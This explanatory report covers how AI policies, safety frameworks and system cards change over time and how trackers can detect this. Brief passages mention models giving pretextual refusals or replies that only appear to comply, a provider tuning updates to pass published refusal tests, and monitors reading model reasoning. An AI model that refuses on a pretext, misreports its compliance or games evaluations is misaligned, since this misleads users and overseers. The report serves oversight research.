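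Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on X that the reports were untrue, that the terms contained no new change, and that the model behaved as before. OpenAI did have an earlier rule on advice, which was among its rules for people who built products on its models. Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024) records that OpenAI split its policy into three lists in January 2024, with universal rules and further rules for these builders. OpenAI merged the lists in October 2025 and rewrote the rule on advice again in November 2026.

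| | Before October 2025 | From 29 October 2025 | From 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | People building products on OpenAI's models | Everyone who uses OpenAI's services | People building or offering AI tools that advise others |
| **Advice covered** | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | Tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice | Tailored advice that requires a licence |
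| **Condition for allowing it** | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that AI was used and of its limits | Appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Appropriate involvement by a licensed professional |
| **Related ban** | None in this clause | None in this clause | Nobody may imply that the AI holds professional credentials |

The restriction was not new, as Singhal said, but the merger extended it from builders to every user. The merger also loosened the rule by removing the duty to disclose the use of AI and replacing "review" with the vaguer "appropriate involvement". Zhu's codebook counts a mixed change to a company's own commitment as weakened and flags it, but for a rule that binds customers, a tracker would do better to log each part of the change separately.

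It is less clear whether the October 2025 rule covered a person asking about their own symptoms. The rule prohibited using the service for the "provision" of tailored advice, and someone who asks a question isn't obviously providing advice to anyone. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* saw the clause mainly as a way to shift responsibility to users. The 2026 wording largely settles the question, since it covers only tools that advise "others".

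Readers would not have learned any of this from OpenAI's explanations. The changelog for October 2025 mentions only a universal set of policies across its products. The summary of the November 2026 revision has four points, and none mentions the advice rule. The closest, about "requirements for high-stakes uses", more naturally refers to a separate rule on automated actions in areas such as housing and medicine. A reader who took that phrase to cover the advice rule as well would call the change partly announced rather than silent.

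Comparing documents cannot show whether Singhal's claim about the model's behaviour is true. Checking it would require asking the same service the same medical and legal questions before and after the merger.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu's study measures how often a company's own explanation fails to identify a material change. It covers the twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Seven had revised theirs under a new version label, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs, and the resulting 710 entries include 173 commitments that first appear in the later version of a pair.

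Each material change is classed as announced, partially announced or silent. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The explanation may refer to a whole class of commitments, as long as it gives the direction. A change is partially announced if the company names the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance of the change.

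| Change | Company's explanation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta will now deploy a high-risk model if mitigations lower the risk, where it had promised not to release it | Its changelog gives the old and new rules | Announced |
| Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" and the years 2020–2024 from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | It had "sharpened" its definitions | Partially announced |
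| Microsoft halved the frequency of its framework discussions | It was "adjusting" how often it updates the framework | Partially announced |
| OpenAI replaced a promise of access for outside researchers and governments with an optional clause on outside evaluation | None of its twelve changelog items mentions this | Silent |
| Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to act promptly to reduce risk (version 1.0 to 2.0) | No mention | Silent |

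If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that are silent, then

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation. These eight contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252 / 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes and is 118 / 392, or 30%.

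| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

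The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanation for any of them. Leaving them out makes the industry look better, because they contain another 88 material changes that no company text identified. Counting those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Zhu also left out Anthropic's five redlined revisions. Including them would lower the rates, since a redline shows every change.

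Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but left 58 of its 86 material changes unannounced or only partially announced. Google DeepMind's explanation of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest, and therefore best, strict rate of the eight. Explanations with more separate items tended to identify more changes, but eight pairs are too few to be sure. Itemised lists did slightly better than narrative posts, with strict rates of 61% and 70% respectively. In a permutation test, a gap that large had a 13% chance of arising if format made no difference.

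### Whether companies are quieter about weakening

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This share excludes the 173 additions, many of which are new obligations. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. Companies therefore mostly loosened their existing commitments, but the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily get weaker.

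By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent (p = 0.022). The p-value overstates the evidence because changes in the same revision aren't independent, as Zhu points out when comparing formats. The gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs, though in one of them it was only two percentage points, and several pairs had four or fewer strengthenings.

The gap almost disappears under the lenient measure, with companies leaving out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely. The gap comes mainly from how precisely they described the changes they did mention.

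Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Under structural secrecy, the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would leave many changes unrecorded, but it would not explain why weakenings are left out more often. Under decoupling, an organisation keeps what it shows outsiders separate from what it does, so unfavourable changes should be harder to see. Zhu finds that the direction of the gap fits decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The evidence for decoupling over people simply overlooking changes looks weak, because there is no clear gap on the lenient measure.

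### How reliable the coding is

No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model did the first pass, and other runs of Claude models checked it. Anthropic, whose policy supplied two of the eight pairs, makes those models. Agreement between the runs shows that the codebook gives similar results each time, but not that a policy lawyer would get the same results.

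The checks measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a sample of 50 entries, two further Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material. They scored 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent. Both of these scores are below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

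Most of these disagreements were about the line between announced and partially announced, which affects the strict rate. The line between partially announced and silent has also been hard to draw. The lenient rate was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and ended at 30%, mostly because 84 changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both silent and partially announced changes. The 64% is therefore less sensitive to this kind of recoding than the 30%, which depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count as a partial announcement.

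The count also depends on the size of the unit, since splitting one commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Duties to explain a revision

California is one of two jurisdictions that now require companies to give some explanation when they change their safety policies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material modification". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company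 can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A weaker framework is easier to comply with, so the wording of a revision can have legal consequences.

In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. When they update it, they must attach a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Other duties apply when a model changes.

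Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. For example, Anthropic wrote in the March 2026 changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework that it had revised its risk tiers to fit its evolving threat models and capability assessments. This statement gives a reason, but not the old tiers, the new ones or the direction of the change. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so a new reader can't check what changed.

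Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this duty. The comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 suggests that a redline alone isn't quite enough, since Anthropic's doesn't give the direction of two of the five changes. Zhu also warns that a company could bury important edits among trivial ones. Adding a short list of material changes to the redline would deal with both problems, though the company would still decide what to call material.

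There is little sign so far that the California duty has made explanations more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

### When practice and wording move separately

A company may keep doing what it promised after deleting the promise, or stop while the promise is still in its policy. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies against 65 criteria, list this as a limitation of their work. They suggest that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' internal use than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account. On this view, a tracker that logs a weakened clause has recorded only a change in what the company can be held to. For example, the disappearance of OpenAI's promise of outside access doesn't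 show that OpenAI gave governments or researchers less access.

Vague promises also make real changes harder to detect. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, partly because many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company that never gives a number can relax its standard without changing the text. Readers could see that Google DeepMind had removed "2x" from its threshold only because an earlier version included it.

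Outsiders can check how a company applies its content rules by recording what its models refuse to do. Dai and colleagues did this in 2025 with a system called AI Watchman. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and used the same version of each page throughout. Every two weeks, AI Watchman asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page. It counted a refusal when the service returned an error or the reply contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia articles rarely break content rules, so overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

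Much of the gap in refusal rates between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may come from refusals that cited the length of the text, though Dai and colleagues read the gap as confirming OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 refuses less. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. If those shares hold for the overall rates, leaving out such refusals gives about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may sometimes have been a pretext, since GPT-4.1 declined a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer pages more than 380 times during the study. AI Watchman's rates also omit replies that only appear to comply, such as those that replace part of the text without saying so. Newer models such as GPT-5 give these replies more often, so some of the fall in refusals could be a change in how the model refuses.

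Two jumps in refusal rates stood out, and OpenAI had not announced either. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages didn't increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These percentages are based on few pages. GPT-5's 20% came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

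AI Watchman normally sends each prompt once per round, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the GPT-4.1 prompts 100 times.

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds. If its true refusal rate for that page had been a steady 75%, a single run would have missed the refusal a quarter of the time, and two successive runs would have disagreed 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Tracking such a page with one run per round would therefore often record a false change. The reruns show how GPT-4.1 behaved in September, but not in July, because nobody ran the same prompts 100 times then. There is stronger evidence of a real change for "Abortion", which GPT-4.1 had only just begun to refuse. At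 a constant refusal rate of 88%, it would go three rounds without an explicit refusal only about twice in 1,000 tries.

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion pages probably increased, but they are more cautious about why. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September, and the rise in refusals of pages about Israel coincided with news of ceasefire talks in Gaza. OpenAI might have changed an internal policy in response, but a retrained filter or an unrelated update could have had the same effect. A tracker can log both increases as unannounced changes in refusals and mark the policy cause as a guess.

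Refusals measured through an API may also differ from what most people see. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the APIs and the web versions, and found that the web versions consistently moderated more strictly. Dai and colleagues tried to approximate ChatGPT by combining the model's refusals with the results of OpenAI's separate moderation service, which flags harmful text. Wider coverage would take longer, since one round of prompts already takes about ten days. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) acknowledges that following many topics, models and languages over time is expensive, but argues that chatbots' growing influence on political debate justifies the expense.

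## Matching system cards to the models they describe

Most company policies cover a whole service, but a system card reports tests of particular models. Anyone who uses cards to track safety over time has to work out which model each result belongs to and whether customers can still use that model, and the card's title and date are often not enough to establish either.

### New cards, variants, edits and repeats

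| What the developer publishes | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A card for a new model | GPT-5, August 2025 | Treating a successor as an update of the old model |
| A shorter card or addendum for a variant | Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | Reading missing tests as missing results |
| An edit to a card already published | GPT-5.5, 24 April 2026 | Logging a new model, or overlooking new results |
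| Results repeated from an earlier card | Filter tests in the GPT-5 card | Counting one test twice |

GPT-5 replaced several product lines at once, so OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) pairs each older model with its successor.

| Label in the card | Kind of model | Takes over from |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Fast, smaller | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning | o3 |
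| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reasoning, smaller | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Reasoning, smallest | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | Reasoning, pro setting | o3 Pro |

The table shows which product replaced which, but not whether they share weights. The six new labels cover only five models, because gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation. A tracker can use the pairs to continue a series such as "the fast model in ChatGPT", as long as it marks where each new model begins.

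System cards for model variants rely on earlier cards. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement on Opus 4, ran an abridged set of safeguards tests, and referred readers to the Claude 4 card for details of its approach. If a test has a result for Opus 4 but not for Opus 4.1, Anthropic may not have run it on the later model.

A variant's card can also give an existing model a second name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls GPT-5.5 "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion with the Instant model. A tracker that matched names exactly would list "GPT-5.5 Thinking" as a separate model with no card. OpenAI also explains that it compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant because there is no GPT-5.4 Instant, so the gap in the numbering isn't a missing entry.

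### Edits after publication

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April 2026 and updated it a day later to describe the safeguards for API customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the model reached the API on the day of the update, which explains the timing. A long-run record should list the update as a new channel with its own safeguards, not as a new model.

On the same day, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card, more than eight months after publishing it. The section reports how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. The page still carries its original date of 7 August 2025, and only the note at the head of the section gives the real date. A tracker that dated every result by the card would therefore place these tests in the wrong year.

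Anthropic lists edits to its system cards in changelogs, which mix trivial and serious corrections. On 10 February 2026, it lowered one score in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6%. The same day, it changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a sentence about a commitment. The new wording is narrower, but Anthropic said it made the change to match the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. If that card does contain the word "frontier", the edit corrected a misquotation and did not change the commitment.

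In the first version of the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reported training the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), it had actually trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it hadn't trained on. The edit didn't change the model, but anyone who had logged the public scores as evidence of general ability needed to revise the entry.

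A tracker that watches only one address can easily miss these edits. Copies of the Opus 4.6 card from before and after the February corrections sit at different addresses, so the older file could stay unchanged even after a newer one replaced it as the current version. It's safer to watch the page that links to the card.

Automated summaries of edits need checking too. When the GPT-5.5 card's page changed in early September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed links to two articles, one of them about an incident at Hugging Face. The before-and-after text in the same entry shows that OpenAI removed only one link. The link to the article about the incident had moved to another line, and the card itself had not changed.

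### Results that belong to another model

Two filters screen GPT-5's conversations for dangerous biology. OpenAI had already tested them for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, so it reprinted those results instead of running new tests. In the earlier tests, the second filter caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of hard cases. Reusing the result is reasonable if the filters are identical. But a record that listed 83.8% for both products would seem to show stable performance across two measurements, when OpenAI had taken only one.

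A system card can include results for a model other than the one in its title. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes a poll in which 130 employees estimated how much AI had raised their output, with a geometric mean of about four times. They were rating Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic didn't survey staff about Opus 4.7, and it put little trust in the number even for Mythos Preview because it didn't expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable.

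The scores a system card lists for older models as a comparison may not match the scores first published for those models. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 card that its scores for older live models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Anthropic found a bug in the averages in its Mythos Preview card and fixed it for the Opus 4.7 card, so an average for Mythos Preview can differ between the two cards without any change in the model.

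The number of attempts can also change a score. In the ChatGPT agent card, the model failed all 16 attempts at an exercise in gaining higher access to a small computer network. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran 30 attempts, and ChatGPT agent succeeded once. A model that always had a one-in-30 chance of success would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so these results are no evidence that it improved. But OpenAI's main measure for these exercises is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. By the usual calculation, pass@12 would be zero for the older card's results and 40% for the newer card's, because a random 12 of the 30 attempts would include the successful one 40% of the time.

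A tracker can avoid most of these errors by storing each number with the model tested, the test date, the card in which the number first appeared and the number of attempts.

### From a test result to a live model

Even when a result in a system card belongs to the model in the title, it may come from a version that customers never used. To connect the result to a version they did use, you need to know which snapshot the developer tested, whether its identifier still works, and whether an outsider can confirm that the identifier leads to that snapshot.

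| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Name in the card** | gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-main | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| **Name in the API** | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, among others | `claude-opus-4-7` |
| **Snapshot tested** | Not specified | The final one, unless the card states otherwise |
| **Outside confirmation** | Not possible | Not possible |

Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI doesn't state which dated snapshot of GPT-5 produced the results in its system card. A good guess is `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, because API customers get the thinking model, according to the card, and the snapshot's date is the day OpenAI published the card. But that guess can't cover every result, because the card draws on several versions.

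SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two versions of gpt-5-thinking on questions about human pathogens. The version labelled 13 July scored 53.7%. The version labelled 26 July, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful without the usual safety training, scored 42.9%. The gap could come from the missing safety training, the different checkpoint or both. A tracker that recorded only "gpt-5-thinking" could end up with either score.

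The settings also differ. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks with the model at its highest trained verbosity, which was higher than any setting the API offered. A customer who called the same snapshot might still get different scores.

OpenAI's October 2025 addendum includes another version that is hard to match, labelled "gpt-5-aug-15". It gave 49% false answers on SimpleQA, while gpt-5-main in the August card gave 47%, with the same accuracy. The two labels may refer to one model tested twice, or OpenAI may have updated the model in the week after launch. The scores are too close to tell which.

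Repeating a public test wouldn't prove which model someone is using. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking scored 55% and o3 scored 54%, so someone who measured 55% through the API could be using either model. Their rates of false answers, 40% and 46% respectively, separate them better. Agreement on many tests would make a match more plausible, but OpenAI keeps several of the most important tests private.

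Customers could call `gpt-5-2025-08-07` when Abraham and Bucknall did their study, but in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire a GPT-5 snapshot. Anyone planning a comparison should first check which snapshots are still available. After a model is shut down, its system card remains a valid historical record, but nobody can test the card's claims against the model.

Anthropic goes further with Opus 4.7, reporting that the results in its system card come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place, unless the card states otherwise. According to the technology site All Things How, customers call the model as `claude-opus-4-7`. Anthropic's rule is that such an identifier always refers to the same weights. Readers who rely on Anthropic's statements can therefore match most of the results to that identifier.

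The exceptions include some of the results that matter most for safety. For its automated tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran several snapshots, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Experts who tested the model by hand used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, because their work takes longer. These choices make sense for finding the most that the model could do if misused, but one row of scores can then describe several models, none of which customers can use.

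Taking the maximum also pushes scores up. Suppose every snapshot of Heron would score 48% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points from chance. The best of five snapshots would then average about 50.3%, and the best of ten about 51.1%. If Larkfield tested one snapshot of Heron 2 and ten of Heron 3, Heron 3 would look about 3 points better even if the two models were equally capable. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 4.7 scored 50.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. A gap that small means little unless we know how many snapshots of each model were tested.

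Even if the weights match exactly, the rest of the served system may differ from what the system card describes. Anthropic measured how often two of its models acknowledged other points of view, both through the API and on claude.ai, where a system prompt asks for even-handedness.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **API** | 45.7% | 41.4% | −4.3 points |
| **claude.ai** | 52.9% | 60.2% | +7.3 points |

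The new model did worse in one place and better in the other. A tracker that recorded only one figure could show either a decline or an improvement, and each would be accurate for some users.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how far providers let outsiders follow this chain. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions in seven groups, from version names and changelogs to safety tests and terms of service. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The mean was 16.4 points, or 44% of the 37 available, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

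| What the provider does | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

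Providers are good at publishing documentation but bad at linking it to the models they serve. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that this link is what's missing, since most of these companies clearly do run safety tests. The link is even weaker for products like ChatGPT. None of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

The totals are less informative than the individual rows. A provider earns one point for naming the tested snapshot but can earn three on a question with a numerical answer, such as how many days' notice it gives before retiring a model. OpenAI earned the most points, but none for naming the tested snapshot or allowing verification. Cohere came first by percentage, 62.9% to OpenAI's 62.2%, because the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

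The zero for verification depends on how strictly you read the question. Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to trace an API response back to the evaluation of the served snapshot. There is a good case that Opus 4.7 meets that definition, since a fixed identifier leads to a card about the final snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because nobody outside Anthropic can check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the identifier match those tested. That standard is fair for a regulator, but it gives Anthropic the same score as providers that don't name a snapshot at all.

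The single point for naming the snapshot, which went to Anthropic, was also a judgment call, and a stricter rater would have made the total zero out of nine. Abraham and Bucknall call the point partial because outsiders still can't verify that the served model is the one named. They add that some of the scores come from several snapshots.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Each score comes with a source, an access date and a quoted passage, so readers can check it. Abraham and Bucknall also searched for counterexamples on the questions where every provider scored zero, so the zeros are probably more reliable than the exact totals.

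Terms of service may restrict outsiders who want to test the link between a system card and a model themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which might or might not cover an independent safety test. That uncertainty could deter researchers. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

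### When a changed model counts as new

A developer's duty to test or report again can depend on whether an altered model counts as new, under either the law or the company's own policy. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for repeating its full tests was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. By the time of Opus 4.7, the company was asking whether a model was "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. It decided that Opus 4.7 met this standard, comparing it with Opus 4.6, and published the required discussion in its system card.

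Under European Commission guidelines, as a rough test, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose Larkfield trained Heron with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to pass the threshold. If it used a thousandth of that to remove Heron's refusals, it would stay well below the threshold, however dangerous the result. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the rest of a served system.

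California's SB 53 covers changes by the original developer, which must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

The EU test uses only computing power, so a model's name doesn't affect the result. Under SB 53, a developer that wanted to avoid another report would have a reason to call an update minor and keep the old name, although a new name attracts customers and press coverage. A developer could also stay under a fourfold threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the threshold counts from the last fully tested model. If Larkfield doubled Heron's effective compute twice after a full test, each release would have only twice the compute of the one before, but the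 second would have four times the compute of the model last tested in full.

A tracker shouldn't infer the amount of testing from a model's name. Opus 4.1 got a new name but only an abridged set of safeguards tests. GPT-5.5 Instant sounds like a minor variant, but OpenAI gave it its own card and, for the first time with an Instant model, applied the safeguards it reserves for high capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Neither case suggests that the company chose the name to avoid a duty.

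### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each tied to its own duty. They leave regulators to set the numerical thresholds.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A large shift on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
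| **Drift** | Replies to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| **Component** | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, tokenizer or similar parts | Log the change within a fixed period |

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 would probably have set off the capability trigger, because it more than tripled the share of acceptable replies in one set of mental-health conversations. An improvement can justify new tests as much as a decline can, because something else may have got worse. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 would have set off the component trigger, even with the weights unchanged.

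Providers could tune their models to the tests, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. Suppose a regulator allows the refusal rate on 500 published prompts to change by at most 5 points. Larkfield could adjust an update until it met this limit, while refusals of other medical questions rose by 20 points. It might do this by accident if its engineers checked each version against the published prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set. Both would help, but new prompts break the series unless someone runs the old and new sets side by side. The public also can't check a result from a secret test.

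The component trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scores, but only the provider knows when it has edited a filter or a system prompt. Outside probes could catch some unlogged edits, which is one reason Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. The timing of that notice would matter, since a provider told before a test could give the tester's requests special treatment.

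## Linking records and classifying each event

A long-run record usually draws on several sources, such as a release tracker, a leaderboard and a provider's changelog. Before classifying what happened to a model, someone has to decide which entries refer to it, a task known as record linkage. A wrong link can make a model appear to have changed when it didn't, or hide a real change.

### Matching names

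Most people start by matching names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. One model can appear as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or "OpenAI GPT-4", so a program called a resolver looks up each name in stages. It first searches a table of known aliases for the exact name. If that fails, it ignores capitals and separators, so that `MMLU-Pro` matches `mmlu pro`. It then tries removing the suffix if it is on a short list. If nothing works, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review.

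The suffix list is short because a longer one might merge different models whose names begin alike. For models, the resolver removes endings that mark a file format or a quantised copy. A tracker that logs quantisation as a real change would have to keep the quantisation endings. Merging `gpt-4` with `gpt-4-0613` is also risky because they are the same model only while the alias points to that snapshot. The resolver keeps each original name beside the standard one, so users can undo a merge.

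Reuel and colleagues sampled 200 names of each type and checked the resolver's results by hand. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. A score is filed correctly only if all three names are resolved correctly, which would happen about 66% of the time if the errors were independent (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The actual share could be higher, because the sample gave rare names the same weight as common ones. It could be lower for new data, because the team had refined its rules on the collection it sampled from.

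These errors affect the collection's apparent findings. Reuel and colleagues report that only one party had published results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Splitting one benchmark into two would inflate the first figure, and merging two benchmarks would inflate the second. The team acknowledges both risks but doesn't estimate their size.

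Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched models on Arena to models on OpenRouter to compare ratings with use. They removed provider names and routing labels, then compared the remaining letters and numbers. They accepted matches between names with different date stamps, and checked the remaining heavily used models by hand. The 213 models they matched, out of 408 on OpenRouter, accounted for 71.3% of all tokens.

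Raman and colleagues avoided general fuzzy matching, which accepts any two names that look enough alike. It works well for misspelt surnames but badly for model names, because `gpt-4` and `gpt-5` differ by one character and are different models, while `gpt-4` and "OpenAI GPT-4" look less alike and may be the same. A wrong match would have paired one model's usage with another model's ratings. The team left the codenames of unreleased models unmatched and counted all unmatched tokens as going to models far below the leader, so its estimates of top models' usage are more likely to be too low than too high.

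Treating two models as one (a false merge) can hide a real change, while treating one model as two (a false split) creates a false change. Looser matching rules produce more false merges and stricter ones produce more false splits, as these invented names show.

| Names | Rule that matches them | Same model? |
|---|---|---|
| `Heron-2`, `heron 2` | Ignore capitals and separators | Almost certainly |
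| `heron-2`, `heron-2-gguf` | Ignore file formats | Yes, unless the conversion also quantised it |
| `heron-2`, `heron-2-4bit` | Ignore quantisation | Not if coarser weights count as a change |
| `heron-2-0201`, `heron-2-0601` | Ignore dates | Probably not |
| `heron-2`, `heron-2-pro` | Accept similar spellings | Unclear, since "pro" may be only a setting |

False splits can distort a trend even when every entry is accurate. Raman and colleagues used the effective number of models, 1 / Σ sᵢ², to measure how widely customers spread their use, where sᵢ is model i's share of the tokens. Two models with half the tokens each give 2. If one of them appears under two names, each with a quarter of the tokens, the result is 1 / (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 2.67, though nobody has switched models. On OpenRouter, the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. False splits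 are unlikely to be the main reason, because the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold, and giving one developer's model a second name doesn't affect that figure.

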